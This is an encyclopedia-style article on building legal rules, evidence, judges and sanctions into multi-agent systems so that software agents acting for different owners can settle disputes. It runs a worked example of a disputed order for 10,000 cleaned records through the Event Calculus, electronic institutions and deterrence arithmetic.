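# Legal systems written into multi-agent systems to settle disputes between software agents

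## What a legal system for software agents would be

A legal system for software agents is a set of rules, with procedures for judging and penalising breaches, that designers build into a computer system. It lets programs working for different owners settle their disputes within that system, without a human court. Artificial intelligence researchers have proposed such systems since the 1990s, often for electronic markets. The subject became commercial in 2025 and 2026, when companies began letting programs built on language models buy, sell and pay, and several organisations drafted protocols for handling the resulting disputes.

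In this field, an agent is a program that chooses and takes actions for someone without approval of each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A program that reorders printer paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes barely qualifies as an agent, but one told to keep the office supplied clearly qualifies if it picks the sellers, negotiates prices and pays.

If a single firm wrote all the agents, it could treat a dispute between two of them as a bug and fix it. Disputes are harder to settle in an open system, where different parties built the agents and nobody can fully inspect their inner workings. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) defines such a system by three criteria: outsiders do not know how the members work inside, the members need not share any idea of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Other definitions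 require that agents can come and go freely, but this one does not. In a system that meets the three criteria, some members will break the rules, by accident or because they benefit, and a judge will have to rely on what an agent did because it cannot see what happened inside the agent.

The rules in question are norms. A norm says what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent may be able to break it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast norms with constraints, which nobody can violate. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. With a norm, the taxi can speed and the authority can waive the fine afterwards; a device that capped the motor at 50 would rule out both. (Researchers call it regimentation to make a breach impossible, and enforcement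 to leave it possible and attach a consequence.)

### An order for 10,000 records

Suppose a German company's agent orders 10,000 cleaned records for $400 from a Delaware company's agent. Cleaning roughly means removing duplicates, filling gaps and making formats uniform. When the file arrives, the buyer's agent checks it, and 9,700 records pass. The seller's agent requests payment of the $400, but the buyer's agent replies that the seller has not fulfilled the order. No human at either company has looked at any of this.

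At four cents a record, the 300 failures are worth $12, which would buy a couple of minutes of a commercial lawyer's time, so neither company would sue. But an agent that places one such order may place thousands, so the companies can't ignore the problem.

The two agents may be at odds over any of four things, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

The buyer's and seller's agents may disagree about what happened. Perhaps the buyer's checking program has a fault, the file was damaged on the way, or the buyer's agent reported a false count to get a discount. Evidence such as a copy of the file, the version of the checking program, and a log of messages with times can settle this. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would show whether both agents hold the same file, but not whether its records are clean. Payment companies have started to produce evidence of this sort,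 though someone still has to use it to judge the dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's payment protocol for agents records the information presented to each participant. Its headline adds that the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

Suppose instead that both sides accept the count of 9,700 but disagree about what the rule means. The seller may have promised 10,000 records that had gone through a cleaning process, or 10,000 that would pass the buyer's test. The two sides may also disagree about whether 97 per cent is close enough. The logs don't contain the answers. Slavkovik and colleagues assign this task to what they call the institution, meaning the agents or software that monitor and maintain the norms. The institution must decide whether the facts count as the condition written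 into the rule.

Better drafting would reduce the problem. ICLRC (2025), a Russian centre for research in international law, proposed wording to a United Nations working group under which the parties to a data contract may agree on the number of records or an approximate range, on data quality, and on the methods of validation. An order for "9,500 to 10,000 records, validated with this program" would have settled most, but not all, of what these two agents could argue about. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that cases no rule clearly covers are bound to arise, and there is no obvious reason why disputes between software agents would be an exception.

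### Which rule, and whose bill

The agents may also disagree about which rule applies, and this is surprisingly hard to settle for the $400 order. Every contract has a governing law, the legal system by which courts interpret and judge it. Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, lets the parties choose that law for all or part of the contract.

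Say the agents chose Delaware law. Delaware, like other US states, has enacted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on trade. The Delaware Code's *Buyer’s rights on improper delivery* (2019) provides that if goods "fail in any respect to conform" to the contract, the buyer may reject the whole delivery, accept the whole, or keep some commercial units and reject the rest. The rule has exceptions for instalment contracts and for agreed limits on remedies. Nebraska has the same wording, and an annotation in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-601* cites a 1972 case for the plain reading. On that reading, the German company could send back all 10,000 records because 300 are bad, and pay nothing.

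The United Nations convention on international sales of goods would probably lead to a different result. Germany and the United States have both joined it, and many courts hold that it applies when a contract simply chooses Delaware law, because the convention is part of US law. Under Article 51 (CISG-online, *Art. 51 CISG*), a buyer who receives a partly defective delivery has remedies for the defective part, but may cancel the entire contract only if the failure amounts to a fundamental breach. Article 25, on which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has compiled a digest of court decisions, limits that term to breaches that substantially deprive the other party of what it was entitled to expect. A shortfall of 3 per cent would seldom qualify unless the buyer needed every record. The German company would therefore probably keep the 9,700 records and pay about $388.

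It is uncertain whether either text applies, because both are about goods. The sales article in the State of Delaware's *Delaware Statutes* covers "transactions in goods", and a data file may not count as goods. In *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, the law firm E+H places data contracts somewhere between licence, sale, access and service, and calls their classification inconsistent. UNCITRAL has been drafting default rules that would fit the order better, because they cover contracts under which a "data provider" provides data to a "data recipient". The rules were not finished in the summer of 2026. UNCITRAL's August note, *The “passive” provision of data* (2026), carried one new provision forward to a meeting in October.

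Mandatory rules are rules of national law that a contract cannot set aside, and a narrower group of them applies even when the parties have chosen a foreign law. Article 9 of the same European Union regulation describes this narrower group as provisions that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Overriding Mandatory Provisions* (2012), the state does not let parties avoid these provisions by choosing another law because the provisions serve its policy goals rather than balance the interests of the two parties. If the records held personal details of people in Germany, European data-protection law would bind the German buyer whatever the two agents had agreed.

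Besides national law, agents may be subject to the rules of the marketplace where they met and the instructions of their principals. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes agents belonging to a single system of norms as an ideal case. For example, the marketplace might require payment within an hour of delivery, while the German company has forbidden its agent to pay for records that fail the check. If the records fail, the agent cannot satisfy both rules. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) illustrates this kind of normative conflict with a shop worker, Andy, who must serve at the cash register from ten to eleven each weekday. Any norm that sends him to the stockroom at half past ten on a weekday conflicts with that duty.

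PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that an agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law. A ruling that "the buyer's agent owes $388" is therefore incomplete until it names the person or company that must pay, usually the principal. Who must pay is less clear if the German company had authorised its agent to spend only $200, or if a fault in the agent's software caused the order.

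Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, describes a much larger version of the problem in the association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* (May 2026). In her hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing agent has a configuration error and accepts a clause that requires the manufacturer to cover claims against its suppliers, even claims caused by the suppliers' own conduct. The agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By the time anyone reads the clause, the company has ratified most of the deals, meaning it has approved them after the fact by taking their benefits. The association is working on a way to record the terms agents agree to, but McCormack concedes that such a record would not settle whether the parties performed or whether the agent had authority.

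Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* that an operator could also escape responsibility by restarting an agent under a new identity, keeping its money and abilities but dropping the debts and penalties attached to the old name. They compare this to the use of shell companies, and propose giving agents non-transferable identities tied to an accountable principal.

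Answerability is easy to overlook if one starts from the agent's point of view. Slavkovik and colleagues cite an older list of five excuses an agent accused of a breach might offer: it did not know, it was unable to comply, a conflicting norm took priority, the act did not count as a breach, or everyone does it. The list covers facts, meaning and conflicts between rules fairly well, but none of the excuses concerns who is answerable for the breach.

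### The parts such a system needs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains Hart's view that a society with only "primary" rules, which tell people what to do and not do, has at best a rudimentary legal system. A developed system also has "secondary" rules about the primary ones: a rule of recognition for telling which rules are valid, a rule of change for adding and removing them, and a rule of adjudication for deciding whether someone has broken one. Hart's account isn't limited to states, so a marketplace for software agents could have all three. To settle the dispute over the data order, it would also need some more practical things, which bring the full list to six.

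1. Rules, in a form that agents can find and apply, and a test for telling which rules belong to the system. "Deliver what the order describes" is a rule; a seller's private view that 97 per cent is good enough is not.
2. A way to change the rules. If quarrels over the word "cleaned" keep coming back, someone must be able to add a definition, and agents must be able to learn of it before it binds them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who governs by secret, retroactive and inconsistent rules. In Fuller's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) sets out, Rex fails to make a legal system at all.
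3. Evidence: the order, the file, the result of the check, and proof of what each principal authorised.
4. A judge, which might be a program, a person or a panel. What makes it a judge is institutional power, the capacity, given by rules, to create a new official fact by an act, as a chair closes a vote.
5. A remedy, such as a $12 discount, 300 replacement records, a full refund, or a mark against the seller's reputation.
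6. Someone able to carry the remedy out. If a third party holds the $400 in escrow, meaning until the dispute is over, it can send $388 one way and $12 the other. If the buyer still has the money, a ruling against it is so far only a message.

A commitment between agents can itself specify who will settle disputes about it. Artikis and Pitt review a model by the computer scientist Munindar Singh in which a commitment has the form C(x, y, G, p). Here x owes it to y to bring about p, and G is the group that resolves disputes between them. For the data order, x is the seller's agent, y is the buyer's agent, p is the delivery of 10,000 cleaned records, and G might be the marketplace.

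The parties can also take a dispute outside the system to arbitration, in which private judges they agreed to use make a binding decision, called an award. The two approaches can also be combined. The payments company Circle has outlined a plan for AI jurors or arbitrators to work alongside human ones in deciding whether to release an agent's payment, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Circle's chief executive did not describe the plan as running yet.

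Some philosophers would remove the sixth item, enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument, associated with Joseph Raz, that a cooperative and well-meaning community could have a legal system that relies on voluntary compliance, with no enforcement. This may well be right about the concept of law, but it does little to help the seller in an open system, where members have conflicting goals and nobody can check whether the buyer's agent is well-meaning.

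### Neighbouring ideas

A legal system for software agents governs the agents' dealings with one another, and the operator of a private marketplace can write its rules. Similar names are used for the law that governments impose on the makers and users of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. That law places duties on people and companies, public authorities enforce it, and it applies whether or not agents have disputes with one another.

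The other is software that helps human judges. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015) includes Ken Satoh's summary of PROLEG, a program that simulates the reasoning of a Japanese civil judge. PROLEG stores the law as general rules with exceptions. When the evidence is incomplete, it reaches a result using the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses if a fact stays unproven. A judge who consults PROLEG still decides the case. But the same program, unchanged, could decide the dispute over the data order if a marketplace's rules gave its output the power to release the $400.

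Work on these systems addresses three questions. The first is how the rules and rulings operate, including what form a norm must take for a program to use it and what steps take a judge from 300 bad records to a decision about money. The second is whether designers must encode and enforce all the rules, or whether a system can work with some breaches possible and some rules unwritten. The third is how a ruling inside such a system can coexist with national law, when either company may still take the matter to a court in Germany or Delaware.

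## How rules for software agents were first written down, in the 1990s

One of the first formal theories of rules for agents came from robotics. A project at Stanford planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked how such robots could share corridors. No single programmer could plan every movement, and robots that had to negotiate or call a central controller whenever their paths crossed might have time for little else. They proposed social laws, restrictions that a designer chooses in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if all the robots keep to the right, they can avoid meeting head-on without exchanging messages.

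### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out the idea on an n-by-n grid, where n is even. All the robots move at the same time, one square per step, and two robots collide if they occupy the same square.

Their first traffic law, for robots that cannot sense each other, puts them all on one loop through every square and forbids them to stop. On a four-by-four grid, the loop runs right along the bottom row, up the right-hand column, left along the top row, and then zigzags back down through the remaining squares. The gaps between robots never change, so they never collide. But a robot in the bottom-left corner needs 15 moves to reach the square directly above it, and on a 100-by-100 grid it would need 9,999.

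The second law works much better if robots can see one square away and there are only roughly the square root of n of them. Robots travel on a grid of one-way streets with alternating directions, cross junctions on a first-come, first-served basis, and follow a set procedure to enter the blocks between streets. A journey that takes t moves on an empty grid can then be completed in about t + 2n moves. A journey as long as the grid is wide therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

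Shoham and Tennenholtz then stated the design problem in general terms. A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in any state where the sentence φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer picks out some "focal" states, which agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent that obeys it has a plan certain to lead from the first to the second, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law lets an agent better predict the results of its actions, but leaves it fewer actions to choose from.

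The Useful Social Law Problem is the task of finding a useful law or establishing that none exists. It has been proved NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as the number of states grows.

The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a law-making problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true term. In the translation, each clause becomes a step on the agent's way to its goal. The agent can take that step with the action "x" only if the law forbids the action "not x", so finding a useful law also solves the puzzle.

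A designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts, so the difficulty is less serious than it sounds. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified easier cases. A computer can find a useful law in reasonable time if an agent's state breaks down into a few independent components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws apply to each.

A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes that agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents, and Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that when different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. In the German company's order for 10,000 records, for example, a law against delivering bad records would do little if the seller's agent could save money by not cleaning them.

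If the law forbids an action in some state, the formal model gives that action an empty set of possible next states. A designer therefore can't use the model to work out what should happen after an agent breaks the law, such as when a robot drives on the left or 300 bad records arrive.

### Rules that agents can break

The philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot started from the possibility that rules might be disobeyed. They were writing about law and the specification of computer systems, not replying to the work on robots, and they used the library regulations of Imperial College London as their example. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), a revision of a 1992 article, they argued that anyone who has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case needs some form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation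 and permission.

Let d stand for "the seller has delivered by noon". A specification that asserts d becomes false when the delivery is late, and a program that holds both d and "not d" contains a contradiction. Deontic logic adds an operator O, read as "it is obligatory that", so the specification can assert O d instead. O d is consistent with "not d", and together they describe a violation. The violation can then trigger other rules, such as one giving the buyer a right to cancel.

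The standard system also uses O to define prohibition and permission. An act p is forbidden if O(not p) holds, and permitted otherwise. Permission here is weak, meaning only that the act is not forbidden. It does not oblige anyone else to let the agent go ahead.

Jones and Sergot thought that not every rule had to be breakable, and they coined the term "regimentation" for making a breach impossible. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues explain how far regimentation can go in commerce. A bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, because the account exists only in the software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace could refuse to transmit any order that lacks a price, but it cannot make the seller clean the records.

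Shoham and Tennenholtz could prove that their robots would never collide, but a designer who expects some agents to disobey has no such guarantee. Researchers took up the separate question of how far sanctions can make up for this and who should apply them.

### Able, permitted, empowered

Obligation and permission are not enough to describe a contract, because they leave out how one agent's act can change what another agent owes. Lawyers already had terms for such changes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated several meanings of the word "right" early in the twentieth century. *Agent Jurisprudence*, a magazine column by Huhns and Singh from about 1998, introduced his work to software developers. In its example, Bob owns some files and has the power to give Alice the privilege of reading them. He may or may not also have the power to revoke it. Huhns and Singh knew of no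 working system on the web that used Hohfeld's concepts.

Jones and Sergot developed a related notion, institutional power, in 1996. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, illustrates it with a chair who closes a meeting by banging a mallet on the table. Anyone in the room can bang a mallet, but the meeting closes only if that person has the power to close it.

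Power is also distinct from permission. *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, by Artikis and Pitt, presents a voting procedure written as a program. The chair has the power to close a ballot from the moment it opens, but has permission to do so only once more than ten units of time have passed. If the chair closes it after five units, the closure takes effect, but the chair has broken a rule.

The same distinction helps when the German company's agent may spend only $200 but sends the $400 order anyway. The agent was physically able to send the message but did not have its principal's permission. Whether the company is bound depends on the agent's power. If the marketplace's rules empower every registered agent to place orders of any size, the order is valid and the company has a complaint about its own agent. If the rules limit each agent's power to what its principal has registered, the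 message has no effect, and a seller who acts on it has no contract. A list of allowed and forbidden actions cannot distinguish these two outcomes, because the order is forbidden in both.

### The moment a contract begins

The concept of institutional power is based on a formula from the philosopher John Searle: X counts as Y in context C. Raising a hand counts as making a bid in an auction room but not at a bus stop. Jones and Sergot turned the formula into a logical connective, writing X ⇒s Y for "X counts as Y according to the institution s". An agent has the power to bring about Y if one of its acts counts as bringing Y about.

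When two agents make a contract, someone has to choose which event X counts as Y, the existence of the contract. Suppose the marketplace lets a buyer withdraw an order until there is a contract. The seller's agent sends its acceptance at exactly noon. The buyer's agent withdraws the order two seconds later, and the acceptance arrives two seconds after that. If sending an acceptance counts as concluding the contract, the withdrawal came too late and the buyer owes $400 for a proper delivery. If only the arrival counts, there is no contract and nobody owes anything. The agents can therefore disagree about whether a contract exists even if they agree on every entry in the log.

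The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which first met in 1996, wrote early standards so that agents from different makers could work together. One was for the contract-net protocol, a simple form of tendering in which a manager calls for proposals, other agents bid, and the manager awards the task to one of them. Researchers from ALFEBIITE, a European project on open societies of agents, later objected that the standard did not make clear which of these messages established that a contract existed. They pointed out that in the United Kingdom, depending on the legal context, a contract can come into existence when it is signed, posted, delivered or opened.

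FIPA could have left national law to determine when a contract was formed, which might have been sensible for an international standard. But agents would then have needed a way to establish which country's law applied before they could tell whether they had a contract.

The critics traced the gap to FIPA's decision to define the meaning of messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody can inspect in an open system. Artikis and colleagues cite Munindar Singh's argument that outsiders must be able to verify whether an agent is following the rules of communication, so commitments between agents are a better basis than mental states. A "counts as" rule can pass this test, because a marketplace can check whether an agent sent a certain message, and in what role, without having to work out what the agent believed.

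### Computing what holds when

A judge also has to work out from a log of messages who owed what at a given moment. The notation researchers most often borrowed for this was the Event Calculus, which is older than the field. Sergot and the logician Robert Kowalski introduced it in 1986, in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, as a way to reason about periods of time in databases. In one of their examples, Mary's promotion at a university ends her time as a lecturer and starts her time as a professor.

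The Event Calculus has two basic ingredients. Events happen at particular times. Fluents are facts that can change over time, such as "the seller owes a delivery". An event *initiates* a fluent if it makes the fluent true, and *terminates* it if it ends it. In between, the fluent simply persists, so nobody has to record at every moment that the seller still owes the file. One general rule does most of the work. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

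```
holdsAt(F, T)  if  happens(E, T0)  and  T0 < T
               and initiates(E, F, T0)
               and not broken(F, T0, T)
```

Fluent F holds at time T if an earlier event E initiated it and no event between E and T terminated it. A second general rule covers facts that were true from the start.

The designer then adds rules for the particular marketplace. Three are enough for a simple version of the data order, where S is the seller's agent, O the order and F the file:

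```
1. initiates(accept(S, O), owes(S, O), T)
       if  holdsAt(power(S, accept(S, O)), T)

2. terminates(deliver(S, F, O), owes(S, O), T)
       if  conforms(F, O)

3. initiates(deadline(O), breach(S, O), T)
       if  holdsAt(owes(S, O), T)
```

The first rule is a "counts as" rule. If the seller's agent has the power to accept the order, its acceptance creates a duty to deliver. The second rule ends that duty when the seller delivers a file that conforms to the order. The third records a breach if the seller still owes the delivery at the deadline.

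Suppose the buyer's order at time 1 gave the seller's agent the power to accept. The agent accepts at time 2 and delivers at time 5, and the deadline is time 10. Under rule 1, the seller owes a delivery from just after time 2. If the file conforms, rule 2 ends the duty at time 5, and the deadline has no effect. If the file does not conform, the duty remains at time 10, and rule 3 puts the seller in breach from then on.

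Because of the "not" in the general rule, the program treats a fluent as unbroken whenever it finds no event that ended it. This is convenient for a judge who must decide on incomplete evidence, but it means that a missing log entry can change the outcome. If the marketplace's log has lost the entry for time 5, the program will find the seller in breach, and it will reverse that finding once someone restores the entry.

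Artikis and colleagues ran a larger example, in which a mapmaker's agent buys survey data from three competing "explorer" agents through a contract-net protocol. The mapmaker calls for bids at time 1, explorer 2 bids at time 2, and bidding closes at time 3. Explorer 1 bids at time 4. Agents can send any message at any time, so explorer 1 can still send its bid, but the bid has no effect because explorer 1 no longer has the power to make one. After a second round, explorer 2 wins the job but fails to report a result by the deadline. At time 11 the program lists explorer 2 as sanctioned, but the label carries no penalty.

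They could also check the rules before any agent used them, using a related notation called C+. For three explorers and two rounds of bidding, the longest possible run has 22 steps. A program searched for a run of up to that length in which an explorer owed a result for a task it had never won, and found none. That program was too slow to use while agents were trading, but the Event Calculus version was fast enough, at least on examples of this size. Pitt and colleagues later wrote rules for arbitration in the same notation.

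### What the rules took as given

All of these calculations start from a list of events that somebody else supplies. The Event Calculus can derive a breach from the statement that the seller delivered a certain file at time 5, but it cannot verify that statement. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their example, where an explorer meets its obligation by reporting a result. They note that a realistic system would also need outside evidence that the explorer had done the work. Under such a rule, a seller's agent could report that its records were clean without having cleaned them.

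Defining the words in a rule is harder still. Legal theorists call a term open-textured if its definition leaves some cases undecided. The open-textured term in the data order is `conforms`, which none of the three rules defines. The mapmaker example has the same gap. An explorer may bid only for a task that "matches" the one in the call for proposals. A bid to map Wales can answer a call for a map of the United Kingdom, for example, but Artikis and colleagues left it to each application to define what matches. Shoham and Tennenholtz had noticed the difficulty even for robots. They wrote that a law against dumping garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify garbage and public places.

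If the order names a checking program, a designer can replace `conforms` with that program's test. Otherwise someone has to decide whether the file conforms and enter the answer as a fact before the program can apply rule 2.

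## Whether rules must be enforced everywhere, 1997 to 2013

A designer who writes rules for a marketplace must also choose between regimentation, which makes breaking them impossible, and enforcement, which penalises breaches afterwards. Researchers built systems of both kinds from the late 1990s onward, while others argued that a community of agents often did not need either.

*Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) explains why a designer who controls the software might still let agents violate norms instead of using regimentation to make violations impossible. The main reason is that norms can conflict, and the designer may be unable to say in advance which one should give way in every situation. Even a single norm can give the wrong result, as a speed limit can when a driverless taxi is carrying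 a sick passenger.

Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than obligations. A designer can impose a prohibition by disabling the forbidden action. An obligation is harder to impose because an agent can always do nothing, even if the system leaves it only one action.

Some rules need no penalty. An agent that ignores the rules for bidding in an auction has not made a bid, and drivers in ordinary traffic gain nothing by using the wrong side of the road. People are tempted to break rules like those on tax and theft, where the rule-breaker gains and others lose. The seller's duty to clean the German company's 10,000 records is a rule of this sort.

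### Electronic institutions

The best-known regimented systems came from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, where Pablo Noriega's 1997 doctoral thesis modelled auctions between agents on a fish market. His colleagues generalised the idea into "electronic institutions". *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) describes these as a formalism for the rules that structure agents' interactions and determine what agents may and may not do.

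In an electronic institution, agents choose their own messages but must follow set rules of interaction. Criado, Argente and colleagues describe the parts of such an institution in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*. Each agent takes a role, such as buyer, seller or market official. Agents meet in scenes, and each scene has a protocol that fixes which messages an agent in a given role may send, and under what conditions. A further structure specifies how agents in each role may move between scenes. Agents can act inside the institution only by sending messages, and only messages that comply with the conventions have any effect.

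The data order could pass through a negotiation scene, a delivery scene and a payment scene. In the negotiation scene, the seller's agent may make an offer and the buyer's agent may accept it. The seller's agent may ask for its $400 only in the payment scene, which it can't enter until it has sent a file.

Designers drew such an institution with a graphical tool called ISLANDER, which turned the drawing into a file that a program could read. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented AMELI, software that could run any institution specified in this way, so a new marketplace needed a new specification but no new enforcement software.

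AMELI placed a program called a governor between each agent and the rest of the system. Suppose the seller's agent asks for payment before it has sent the file. Its governor looks up the agent's role and scene, checks the message against the rules and the current state of the institution, and finds that the file hasn't been delivered. It then blocks the request, so the buyer's agent never receives it. This check doesn't depend on how the seller's agent works or why it sent the message, so the method suits agents built by strangers. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) states that agents can never violate the norms in an institution specified with ISLANDER.

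That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only messages, which will not show whether the seller cleaned the records on its own computers.

By 2006, a hotel information system based on electronic institutions was running in ten hotels with a total of 2,040 rooms. But a hotel's internal system is a much easier setting than a market where strangers' agents trade.

### A breach the software cannot see

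The Spanish researchers found the limits of the governor when they modelled a real market. Spanish law lets holders of water rights transfer them to other users, and Criado and colleagues describe mWater, an electronic institution for trading these rights. Under its rules, a user may draw water only with a right or a transfer agreement. The parties to a transfer must register it within fifteen days of signing and wait for the river basin's authority to approve it, but it is up to them to start the registration.

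Suppose user A sells its water right to user B for a period, and neither registers the deal. A then sells the same right to user C for an overlapping period, and C registers the deal and gets approval. When C tries to draw the water, there is none, because B is already using it. According to Criado and colleagues, this happens in Spain because nobody can monitor all the negotiations between water users.

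No governor could have prevented the breach. The platform never forces an agent into a scene, so it could not make A and B enter the registration scene. It also could not observe the water itself. The breach was discovered only when two users needed the same water.

Criado and colleagues therefore added a grievance procedure. C files a complaint, and the institution summons B as the other party and A as the seller. They can negotiate, with or without a mediator, or C can choose binding arbitration. In arbitration, C states its grievance, then C and B put their cases to a jury. B produces its agreement with A, believing that this gives it the right to the water. The jury finds that A and B failed to register the agreement and that A sold the same right twice, and it sanctions both.

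The researchers ran this case with three agents on AMELI, which shows that a regimented platform can host a procedure for handling breaches it cannot block. The test doesn't show whether the jury would reach good decisions in harder cases. Criado and colleagues concede that the structure would not be useful until someone added working methods of arbitration, argument and trust.

By then several designers had regimented the rules that protected the platform, such as who may enter and which tools an agent may use, and relied on detection and sanctions for the rest. This division also seems sensible for the data order. The marketplace can block malformed orders and early payment requests, but it needs some way to deal with a seller that delivers dirty records.

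### How large a sanction has to be

A sanction deters a breach only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. If g is the gain from a breach, p the probability of detection and s the sanction, the condition is:

```
p × s > g
```

If the seller's agent can save $30 by skipping the cleaning, and the marketplace catches this six times in ten, the sanction must exceed $50 (30 / 0.6) to deter it. With a sanction of $45, the expected penalty is $27, so the agent still gains $3 by cheating. With a sanction of $60, the expected penalty is $36, and the agent loses $6. If the marketplace caught only one breach in ten, the sanction would have to exceed $300 on an order worth $400.

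The formula assumes that the agent decides by its average result and keeps its $30 even when caught. If the judge also takes back the $30, the agent profits only in the four cases in ten where nobody notices, so a further sanction of more than $20 is enough to deter it.

Derakhshan and colleagues write that a punishment should be severe enough to cancel the gain from a violation, provided that the system normally detects violations and regularly applies the penalty. They distinguish punishments from sanctions that only repair the harm, such as library fines. If nobody else wants the book, the library may even prefer that the borrower return it late and pay. A $12 discount for 300 bad records also compensates the buyer, but its expected cost to the seller is only $7.20, too little to deter a seller that saves $30.

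Very high sanctions can drive out honest sellers, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose the marketplace wrongly convicts honest sellers in 5 per cent of orders. Honest sellers then expect to lose money to sanctions too, so the sanction needed to deter cheating must exceed 30 / (0.6 − 0.05), or about $54.55. With a sanction of $55, an honest seller loses an average of $2.75 per order to false convictions. A seller whose profit per order is smaller than that will stop trading.

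In *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Porto, Lopes Cardoso (2010) proposed sanctions that adapt to the agents' behaviour, so that an institution could secure compliance without making agents too reluctant to sign contracts. He tested the model on simulated populations whose members differed in their tolerance of risk and their concern for others. He found that the more socially concerned the agents were, the less the institution needed deterrent sanctions. This is unsurprising, and the designer of an open system cannot rely on it, because other people decide how concerned its agents will be.

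### Who watches and who punishes

The deterrence condition does not specify who detects violations or who imposes the sanction. Criado and colleagues adopt a classification by Tina Balke, which the table below applies to the data order.

| Who notices the breach | Who responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The agent itself | The seller's agent finds the bad records and refunds $12 unasked |
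| Its counterpart | Its counterpart | The buyer's agent stops ordering from the seller |
| Its counterpart | An authority acting as judge | The buyer's agent complains, and the marketplace rules on the complaint |
| Other agents | The community | Other buyers hear of the bad records and avoid the seller |
| An authority | The authority | The marketplace tests every file and fines the seller |

A marketplace of strangers can't rely on agents to punish themselves. An authority that tests every file would catch many breaches, but it would also have to test thousands of orders that nobody disputes. The other party to the deal can often check for breaches with the least extra work, since the buyer's agent will check the records anyway. But that party has a stake in the outcome and may exaggerate the problem, which is a good reason to have someone else judge the complaint.

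In Lopes Cardoso's prototype, the counterpart may also choose to tolerate a breach. In one of his examples, a university laboratory orders ten computer desks. If the seller misses the delivery deadline, the system records the violation, but the contract continues unless the buyer denounces the breach. When he ran both cases, denouncing the breach ended the contract, but a buyer that stayed silent could still accept the late desks. He suggests that tolerating a delay may be a good decision for a buyer that still wants the contract to succeed.

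This makes detection less likely to lead to a sanction. If the buyer's agent detects nine in ten breaches but complains about only two thirds of those it detects, p in the deterrence condition is 0.6, not 0.9. Complaining must therefore be cheap, because a buyer will not spend $20 on a complaint about $12 of bad records, and a seller that knows this can deliver 300 bad records every time.

### One law, many controllers

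If a marketplace does use an authority, it could run all the rules on one central computer. That computer has a full view of events, so it can easily apply a rule that depends on what several agents have done. But every message has to pass through it. Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) object in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* that this creates a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, and a single point of failure, since the whole system stops when the central store of norms goes down.

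The computer scientist Naftaly Minsky had offered an alternative called law-governed interaction, which he and Victoria Ungureanu described in a 2000 paper. All the agents in a group share one law, and each agent has its own controller, which keeps a copy of the law and a small record about the agent. Whenever the agent sends or receives a message, the controller applies the law to the message and the record, decides whether to pass the message on, and updates the record.

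For example, the law might limit every buyer to $1,000 of orders a day. The controller for the German company's agent starts the day with a balance of $1,000. When the agent orders $400 of records, the controller forwards the order and reduces the balance to $600. It would then block an order for $700 later that day. Thousands of controllers can do this at once without contacting a central computer, yet every buyer has the same limit.

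According to Criado and colleagues, Minsky's software, Moses, scaled better than central enforcement, but its law could not give an agent a new duty because of something another agent did independently. Each controller has access only to the messages that its own agent sends or receives. For example, it would be difficult to express a rule that all buyers must stop ordering from a seller once one of them receives a bad file, because the other buyers' controllers did not handle the delivery.

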